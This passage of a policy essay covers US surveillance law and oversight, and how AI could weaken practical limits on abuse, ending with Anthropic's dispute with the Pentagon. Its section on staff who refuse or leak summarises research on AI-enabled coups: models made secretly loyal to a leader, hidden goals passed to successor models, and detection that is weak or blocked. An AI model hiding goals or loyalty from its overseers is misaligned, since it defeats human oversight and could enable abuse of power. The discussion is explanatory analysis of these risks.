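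The Supreme Court considered phone company records in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. While investigating armed robberies around Detroit, the FBI had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a business, such as the numbers they dial. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply this rule to phone location records because people carry their phones nearly everywhere and can't realistically do without them.

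The latest case involved a "geofence" warrant, which starts with a place instead of a suspect. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a warrant requiring Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first gave police anonymous locations, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

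On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that this was a search. Google's records were even more revealing than those in Carpenter, because they located a phone about every two minutes to within roughly 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining only a short period of data was not a search, but the Court replied that even brief monitoring can reveal someone's politics, religion or relationships.

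Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the ruling. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) quotes Justice Samuel Alito's complaint in dissent that "not one iota of the majority opinion" would affect the outcome. A trial judge had already found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception, which covers police who reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. Carpenter's conviction survived under the same exception.

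The table gives rough gaps between the authorities' early use of each method and the ruling that brought it under the Fourth Amendment.

| Method | Early use in the United States | Ruling | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone taps | About 1895, by New York police | *Katz*, 1967 | About 72 |
| Domestic security taps without a warrant | 1940, on President Franklin Roosevelt's authority | Keith case, 1972 | 32 |
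| GPS trackers on cars | By 1999 | *Jones*, 2012 | At least 13 |
| Phone company location records | By 2005 | *Carpenter*, 2018 | At least 13 |
| Location data on everyone near a crime | 2016, Google's first request | *Chatrie*, 2026 | 10 |

The gap has shrunk, but ten years is still a long time for AI. ChatGPT is only four years old. Police had also used geofences heavily by the time the Court ruled. Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Google received more than 11,000 geofence requests by 2020 and has since begun storing more location data on users' devices. So the justices were partly ruling on a system that Google was already replacing.

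*Chatrie* could affect how courts treat conversations with chatbots. The Court's official summary compares location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with a chatbot seems much closer to an email than to a list of dialled numbers. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whom Jacobs quotes, thinks the ruling "plants the seeds" for challenges to other forms of mass surveillance.

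But the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures by the government, and a developer that volunteers a user's conversation in an incident report usually isn't acting for the government. If the law required such reports, users would have a better argument that the reporting was a government search. The *Carpenter* majority also said it was not considering national security surveillance, so the agencies can argue that these rulings limit ordinary police work more than theirs.

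### Who can sue over a secret programme?

Chatrie learned about the search of his location data because prosecutors used the data against him. Most people whose messages an intelligence agency collects never face a trial, so they would have to sue to challenge the collection.

Anyone who sues in a federal court must have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Amnesty International USA and a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government might well want to watch, and some had started flying overseas to meet them in person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four. The plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly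 would, and the majority held that they couldn't create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

Under this rule, plaintiffs need evidence that only the government has. The Solicitor General had assured the justices that someone could still challenge the law, because prosecutors would notify defendants when they used evidence from Section 702 surveillance. Prosecutors hadn't been doing this, and the Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013, after he found out.

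Even plaintiffs with good evidence can lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said the report would reveal secret equipment. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and very little that looked secret.

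*FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) shows how hard it is to get around the state secrets privilege. In 2006 and 2007 the FBI paid an informant to pose as a convert to Islam and record people in Southern California mosques. He later went public, so the three men who sued knew far more than most plaintiffs do. They argued that FISA lets a judge examine secret surveillance evidence in private instead of dismissing a case. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure does not replace the privilege, but left open whether their case could continue.

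The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, faced problems with both standing and secrecy when it challenged the NSA's interception of internet traffic. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that the foundation had enough evidence of standing, but ended the case to protect state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the foundation's appeal.

These obstacles would matter much less if a security agency refused to license a company's AI model, because the company would know about the refusal and could go straight to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But if the student with the protest leaflet only suspected that an incident report included her chatbot conversation, a judge could dismiss her case for the same reason as Amnesty's.

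### What three challengers obtained

Edward Snowden leaked a secret order addressed to a Verizon company that provided the ACLU's phone service. The ACLU could then sue, because it could show that the NSA had its call records. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, an appeals court in New York ruled that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal, because Congress had only allowed the government to demand records relevant to an investigation, and that couldn't include everyone's records. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, since Congress was already debating the programme, and they later let it run through the six-month wind-down that Congress allowed.

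In 2013 a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, of sending money to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. Officials publicly cited his case as a success for the National Security Agency's phone records programme. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the programme had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld his conviction because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The judges also said the classified file did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case. They held that prosecutors must tell defendants when they intend to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance, which may help later defendants but did not help Moalin.

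Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, won a constitutional challenge to the FBI's surveillance searches but stayed in prison. Agents arrested him in 2011 as he tried to leave the country to join militants in Pakistan. He pleaded guilty without knowing that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance, and prosecutors didn't tell him until 2014. In a decision published in January 2025, a federal trial judge held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for his communications without a warrant. The ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order* (2025) calls the ruling the first of its kind. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the judge refused on separate grounds to exclude the evidence.

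That ruling came more than 16 years after Congress passed Section 702, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The FBI still runs these searches without warrants.

Few defendants will get the same chance. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which prosecutors gave notice that they intended to use certain FISA evidence, and two in 2024. The numbers are low partly because the surveillance is meant to gather intelligence rather than to convict people. But with so few cases, the public courts almost never examine it.

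### A court that usually hears one side

The surveillance court can act without waiting for anyone to sue. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from serving federal judges, and normally only the government's lawyers appear before them. The government usually sends a draft application at least a week early, so the judge can ask questions before the government files the final version.

James Boasberg, the FISA court's former presiding judge, gave examples of such questions at a conference in March, including how officials know the target will use a particular computer "as opposed to his wife". *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that he said judges require the government to change about 20% of applications.

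Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had outside advisers who can argue against the government. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended the rule to the court's yearly approval of surveillance under Section 702. That year the court and its appeals court appointed advisers seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

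Some evidence suggests that the advisers make a difference. One adviser's involvement led to extra limits on what agencies may disclose about Americans when vetting people at the border, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In January 2025, after appointing an adviser, the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. ODNI (2025) explains that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to watch. This is the best example of a court dealing with new technology in time, because the FBI had to justify the technique before using it. In Olmstead and Chatrie, the courts ruled only after the search.

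The court can also act late. In March 2026, it ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" they were already using, The American Prospect (2026) reports. Many demands for information never reach the court. In 2025, the FBI made about 29,000 requests through national security letters, which demand certain records from companies without a judge's approval, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

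### What does a high approval rate prove?

Two sets of official figures give very different impressions of how strict the surveillance court is. The Justice Department counts final applications. It filed 250 for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court allowed surveillance in all of them and modified eight, or about 3%.

The courts' own figures include drafts that the government withdrew after learning a judge would not approve them, and changes judges made at the draft stage. The table uses these figures for electronic surveillance and physical searches, excluding Section 702.

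| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without significant changes | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of the year. Boasberg's 20% fits the 2024 figures well, and judges intervened more often in 2025. They were also unusually strict in 2017, when they denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part. The Washington Times (2018) contrasts this with only 21 rejections in the court's first four decades or so, but at least some of the difference probably comes from how the courts began counting withdrawn drafts.

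Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it allowed at least some surveillance in about 99% of the 2025 cases, even by the broader count. Its defenders reply that government lawyers know what the judges want and rarely send them a hopeless case. Ordinary judges also approve nearly every police wiretap. In 2015, federal and state judges reported authorising 4,148 wiretaps and refusing none.

The defenders are right that a high approval rate doesn't prove the judges are careless, since the rate would also be high if the government had learned to ask only for what it could justify. The modification rate is better evidence that judges read the applications, but it doesn't show how much the changes protect anyone, because a "modified" order might drop a target or merely add a reporting requirement. It can also understate the judges' scrutiny, because it leaves out cases where a judge's questions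 led the government to supply more facts without changing the proposed order.

Neither rate shows whether the facts in an application are true. The judges generally have no independent source of information about a target, so they depend on the FBI to tell them about evidence that weakens its case.

### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last.

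The FBI's surveillance applications left out some facts in Page's favour. The FBI didn't tell the court that another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy. In January 2017 one of Steele's main sources gave the FBI reason to doubt those reports, but agents left this out of all three renewal applications.

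Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the case agents had done this deliberately, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. Three hand-picked teams had made basic mistakes in a case they knew others would scrutinise. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency, and the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient evidence.

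Page's case seems to have been unusually bad. In a follow-up audit, DOJ OIG examined 29 other applications to watch Americans. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors in them to the court, but considered only four material. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, most were technical and none changed a decision of the court. So agents often make small mistakes, but apparently make serious ones much less often. However, the FBI couldn't find the original supporting file for four of the applications, which makes it harder to be confident that they were accurate.

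Inspector General Michael Horowitz, not the judges, discovered the errors in the applications to surveil Page, after his office interviewed more than 100 people and examined over a million documents. A judge also hears only one side before approving an ordinary police wiretap, but a defendant can challenge it later. Horowitz noted that FISA orders had never been tested that way. If Congress required a similar court to approve searches of AI incident reports, it would need to fund regular audits of what agencies told the judges and give an outside adviser access to the underlying files.

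### Prior approval in Britain and Germany

Britain used to let a government minister approve interception alone. After Snowden's leaks, campaign groups and journalists challenged the system at the European Court of Human Rights, where people can bring some challenges to secret surveillance without proving that they were watched. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court ruled that Britain's old rules on bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

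The European Court of Human Rights found three main faults. Nobody independent of the government had approved the warrants, the applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts didn't need specific approval to search for an identifiable person. But the court accepted that countries may intercept messages in bulk if safeguards cover every stage. One judge objected that the ruling would make mass surveillance normal in Europe.

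By then Britain had replaced those rules. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must approve the most intrusive warrants, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must agree. In an emergency, the minister can approve a warrant first, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day afterward to decide.

The British commissioners' annual reports show thousands of warrants approved and very few refused. As in the United States, these figures leave out requests that officials improved or dropped after being questioned. The commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years failed to follow the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data, and hadn't told the commissioners who were approving its warrants. The chief commissioner called its handling of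 the data unlawful and imposed extra scrutiny on new applications. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that some of the earlier warrants had been unlawful as a result.

In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the German constitution's protections for private communications and the press also apply to foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had challenged surveillance by Germany's foreign intelligence service. American courts have generally not given foreigners abroad Fourth Amendment rights, which is why surveillance under Section 702 can proceed without individual warrants.

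The German judges gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law and required supervision by an independent body with court-like powers. Parliament created a council of former senior judges and prosecutors, which reviews important surveillance orders before they take effect. The council reports in secret to a parliamentary committee, so outsiders have little evidence of how often it rejects or changes an order.

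European judges also have some influence over American surveillance. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down a major agreement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. The US government set up a special court to hear Europeans' complaints so that the data could keep flowing. That court is part of the Justice Department, and the Attorney General appoints its judges.

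## Would advanced AI remove the practical limits on abuse?

Spying has had practical limits as well as legal ones. Agencies needed people to read what they collected, had to gather records from many places, and relied on staff who might refuse an order or talk to a reporter. AI could weaken all of these limits, though some much sooner than others.

### Reading everything

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, came closer than most to watching a whole population, but it needed an enormous staff. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. The country had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), or roughly 57 residents for every employee or informer. The United States would need almost six million people to match that ratio.

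American agencies never had nearly that many. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that during the Vietnam War, the Army watched civil rights, antiwar and women's groups with some 1,500 agents, who kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That is about 67 files per agent. To watch many more people, the Army would have had to hire more agents or learn less about each person.

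A rough calculation, which is not a published estimate, illustrates how much of the reading AI could take over. Suppose a million people each write 5,000 words a day in emails, messages and chatbot conversations, or 5 billion words in total. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words, so reading everything would take about 43,000 full-time readers. At $200 a day each, they would cost about $8.7 million a day.

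AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so 5 billion words is about 6.7 billion tokens. In October 2026, the French developer Mistral AI charged $1.36 per million tokens of input to its Mistral Large 4 model. At that price, reading everything once would cost about $9,000 a day, or less than a cent per person. Doing the same for all 340 million Americans would cost about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 1% of US intelligence spending.

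This leaves out some large costs. The agency would have to collect the messages, store them and run the model on secure computers, and it would pay extra for anything the model wrote about them. The model would also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and the model spots 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Investigators would then have about 10,100 names, about 10,000 of them those of innocent people, and would again need a large staff to check them.

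An agency trying to stop attacks would get little use from such a list. A government trying to frighten its critics might not mind the errors, because a mistaken police visit is frightening too. So the need for labour still protects people, but much less when the government doesn't care about accuracy.

The Stasi's informers also sat in people's kitchens and listened, which a language model can't do. AI can only analyse what someone has recorded. But phones and apps now record a great deal that the Stasi would have needed an informer to find out, and much of it is for sale.

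### Data for sale

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them to advertising companies. Data brokers buy this information, combine it with shopping records, browsing histories and public documents, and sell the result to customers that include government agencies. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over location records, but agencies argue that they don't need one to buy similar records.

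The Pentagon admits buying such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security describes press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases shows which websites a person visited.

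A panel of outside experts raised this concern in a report for the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2022). The office released the report in June 2023 after a freedom of information request, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The panel explained that the agencies' rules treat anything the general public can buy as publicly available, like a newspaper, and therefore regulate it lightly. But brokers now sell information on nearly everyone that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, only by investigating a particular person. Sellers often remove the names, but buyers can often identify the people by comparing the data with other data for sale.

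The advisers thought the data was clearly useful for intelligence, and foreign governments can buy it too. They did not tell the agencies to stop buying it. They recommended that the agencies first catalogue what they had, because earlier attempts to work this out from purchasing records had failed. They also asked for clearer rules on sensitive data and audits of how staff used it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded with a policy framework in May 2024. In an accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) accepted that harmless-looking data could threaten privacy once someone combined it and analysed it with "increasingly sophisticated analytic tools". But the framework doesn't automatically treat location data as sensitive. Each agency decides, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to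 apply.

In September 2026 the office published its first report with statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal law enforcement agencies disclose their purchases too.

Older software could already combine these records, but mostly by matching a name, phone number or other identifier that appeared in two databases. Language models can also use the content and style of people's writing. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched anonymous online accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles, and identified some interview participants even though researchers had removed identifying details. Other studies found that models could infer people's politics from text that never mentioned politics.

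An analyst could therefore start without a suspect and ask the model which people in a dataset are likely to attend an immigration protest or organise an anti-abortion rally. Some of the answers would be wrong, and the model might not warn the analyst. One study found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Newer models may estimate this more accurately. But an analyst who expects more blame for ignoring a correct prediction than for acting on a false one has a reason to believe the model even when it might be wrong.

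The scattering of data is already a weak limit on abuse, and AI weakens it further. Congress could restore some of that limit by barring agencies from buying data from brokers. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up.

A bipartisan successor, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still waiting for a vote in October 2026. That month, *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now* (Brown, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, EPIC asks Congress to close the loophole before it renews Section 702. This tactic is sensible because the agencies badly want the renewal, but security officials who want it quickly would probably resist any addition that could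 delay it.

### What agencies already do with AI

The best-documented uses of AI for surveillance in 2025 and 2026 come from immigration enforcement. Hamadanchy described several in his June testimony, relying largely on press reports. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's face with reportedly more than 200 million images. They have used it more than 200,000 times, and neither citizens nor noncitizens can refuse a scan.

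According to Hamadanchy, ICE officials have called an apparent match "definitive" and said an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. This makes a wrong match much more serious, because someone the app misidentifies would normally clear up the mistake by showing a document, but the officer can disregard it. ICE plans to give a related app to local police agencies, possibly more than a thousand of them.

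ICE is also working with Palantir, a data analysis company, on a tool called ELITE. It reportedly shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person, and scores the likelihood that their address is current. Some of the information comes from the federal health department, so details that people gave to get medical care can be used to find them. Another Palantir system, ImmigrationOS, uses AI to identify and track people. These tools save the labour of searching separate records by hand.

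Cameras that read licence plates have spread even more widely. Flock Safety, the largest maker, has about 120,000 in the United States, and they photograph vehicles about 20 billion times a month, according to Truthout's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*. AI lets police search for a vehicle by a dent, roof rack or bumper sticker without knowing its plate number. In 2025 police in Lenexa, Kansas, used plate readers to follow a local activist who had criticised city officials in an article. They were investigating him over petty vandalism, and the readers let them see where he bought his groceries.

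Most of the police who use these cameras are local, but the Border Patrol has its own network of plate readers as far from the southern border as Illinois and Michigan, and permission to use some private ones. In August 2026 the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, reported well over 100 cases of misuse, including officers stalking romantic partners, according to Common Dreams' *Warning US Is 'Moving Toward a Surveillance State'*. These cases show that some officers will misuse an easy search tool for private reasons, without orders. President Trump and FBI Director Kash Patel defend the cameras as useful against crime, and the count of abuses doesn't refute them, because nobody has compared it with the number of proper searches.

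In October, Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using license plate readers or their data. A competing Republican bill would allow the cameras but set rules for police.

Much less is public about the intelligence agencies. Hamadanchy evidently doesn't know how they use AI with Section 702 data, and he wants Congress to ask. The clearest sign of what the Pentagon wants comes from a New York Times account of its talks with Anthropic. According to EPIC's summary of that account, the government wanted permission to use the company's AI to collect and analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. The request doesn't show that officials have done this.

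Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said no extra restriction was necessary because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the government doesn't count buying data as surveillance, so his assurance doesn't cover the use that worries critics most. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security replaced Biden's more detailed rules with a general instruction to respect civil liberties and privacy law. More detailed safeguards were due in September.

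The public may learn more in 2027 about what technology contractors do for the Department of Homeland Security. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 25 November Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 contractors, including Palantir and Flock, to ask about this work. The companies can ignore a letter, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

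Agencies have already cut the labour of surveillance with face matching, database software and image search, none of which is close to superintelligence. Even people who think superintelligence is decades away therefore have reason to worry about losing this practical limit on abuse.

### Staff who refuse or leak

People inside the government have not reliably limited abuse. CIA officers opened letters for two decades while their managers knew it was illegal. But leakers helped reporters expose most of the old programmes, and refusals by insiders sometimes mattered too.

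Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, resign or reveal what they know. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit almost entirely. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader could replace the people with software that obeys only him. These systems could help him watch and target his opponents long before he tried to seize power outright.

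One of their examples of a refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who had recently challenged the NSA's watch lists, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency, and an AI system that simply obeyed would not have caused that outcry.

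Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be blindly obedient by default, because lawyers, legislators and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They worry about how officials would settle the details. In one of their scenarios, the military buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and in the rush of an international crisis nobody specifies which takes priority. An AI system might also fail to recognise an illegal order because it lacks information or because an official has given it false information.

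A leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI. He tells these systems to make the next model loyal to him while it appears to serve its users. That model helps build its successor and passes on the loyalty, and eventually the government unknowingly buys copies for its offices or weapons. Government officials could do the same if the government ran the project.

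Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until a chosen moment. But Davidson and colleagues say this deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing. Detection may also improve, since testers can test a model in huge numbers of situations and examine its internal workings and training data. Davidson and colleagues fear that the testers might have weaker AI than the company whose model they are testing, or that the company might deny them access on grounds of national security.

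That objection applies directly to security agencies. Secrecy helps keep a model away from foreign spies, but it also reduces the number of people who could discover a hidden loyalty in it.

The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. One forecast is that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of the human brain's equivalent range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, those chips could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even the low end would be more than ten times the Stasi's full-time staff.

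An agency that received an unreleased model for testing would have a limited form of exclusive access. A state project could have exclusive access permanently, and its leaders could cite security as a reason to keep everyone else out.

Exclusive access might not last long, because rivals could catch up quickly. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, predicts that other developers will soon match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, and that anyone will eventually be able to download something similar. But the post says this would create a different danger, because a small group could then disrupt a government's computer systems at a critical moment without more powerful AI than everyone else has.

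All three dangers depend on AI far beyond what existed when the paper came out in April 2025, and two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. A full coup would therefore need a long chain of events. Ordinary abuse needs much less, since an official who wants files on protesters needs only a system that will compile them without many analysts knowing.

An illegal programme is much less likely to leak when fewer people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance of exposure within a year is about 63%. If ten people know, it is under 10%, and it would take ten years to reach 63%. Real leakers influence one another, and some jobs reveal far more than others, but AI could keep a programme hidden much longer without replacing everyone involved.

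Replacing staff with AI systems could also make abuse harder if developers trained the systems to refuse illegal orders and the government couldn't remove that training. CIA officers opened people's letters, so an AI system that reliably refused to do so would have been a better safeguard than they were.

### AI as an auditor

AI might also make abuse harder, because it could check the work of far more analysts than human auditors can. If the FBI's searches for Americans grew to 10 million a year and each left a 500-word record, the records would total 5 billion words, the same amount as the million people's messages. A model could therefore read a year's records for about $9,000 at Mistral's price.

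An AI auditor could compare each search with the analyst's stated reason and the evidence on file, and hold doubtful searches until a lawyer reviewed them. In the FBI's search for 19,000 campaign donors, for example, software that required evidence for each name could have blocked all but a handful of the names before anyone saw the results.

False alarms would be a smaller problem for an AI auditor than for AI that hunts for violent plotters, because improper searches are much more common than plots. Suppose 1.4% of the 10 million searches are improper, in line with the inspector general's figure for the FBI. An auditor that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the proper ones would produce about 323,000 warnings, of which roughly two in five would be correct. Lawyers couldn't review every warning carefully, but they would find far more violations by checking warnings than by checking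 the same number of searches at random.

AI could also reduce how much private material people read. A model could go through a foreign target's messages and show the analyst only the passages about missile parts, leaving out his cousin's account of her illness. The cousin would benefit, since she would probably mind a stranger reading her emails more than a machine scanning them. But this filtering would give the agency a reason to collect more, since officials could say that no person would see most of it. The same model could also search her emails for something else if someone changed its instructions.

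The best evidence that auditing works comes from audits done by people. The FBI's compliance improved after it began recording reasons for searches and lawyers began reviewing them more closely, but this doesn't show that AI would do the job as well. A good test would mix known violations into real search records, then compare an AI system with a team of experienced lawyers on how many violations each caught and how many proper searches each wrongly flagged. The test would also need to include analysts trying to fool the system, because a dishonest analyst could use AI to write a convincing reason for an improper search.

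Even an excellent AI auditor could check only what the agency recorded, so it would have missed the searches that analysts made with unlogged filters, just as the human auditors did. In 2022, the advisers in ODNI included audits in their list of needed standards, yet according to Hamadanchy, ICE appears to use its face-scanning app without auditing who uses it or why. An agency's leaders could also instruct their own AI auditor to ignore certain searches. To catch abuse that the leaders wanted, someone outside the agency, such as a court, would have to control the auditor and receive its warnings directly.

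## Can AI companies refuse? Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI model can try to limit how an agency uses it by refusing to sell it for certain purposes. The best test of this so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work, and two federal courts have ruled differently on whether it could.

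### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

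In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

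Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs, to get Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Claude too dangerous to buy with forcing Anthropic to supply it because it is essential.

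Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

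Several agencies cut off access within hours. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue twice. A company excluded under the newer law can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic went to Lin's trial court to challenge Hegseth's use of the older law.

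| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's concern | Hostile code or parts in military systems | Risky suppliers of information technology across government |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, but ending with "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation |
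| Ruling | Lin, 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress wrote the older law for covert attacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms isn't a saboteur. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in its public criticism.

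Lin therefore found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

One of the procedural errors she found concerned the risk assessment that Pentagon rules require before a designation. The under secretary for intelligence is supposed to write it, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers because it had the expertise. That may be true, but it meant that the official who wanted better terms from Anthropic also decided whether the company was a threat. If he had held a licensing power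 over AI models, he could have had the same conflict with much more at stake.

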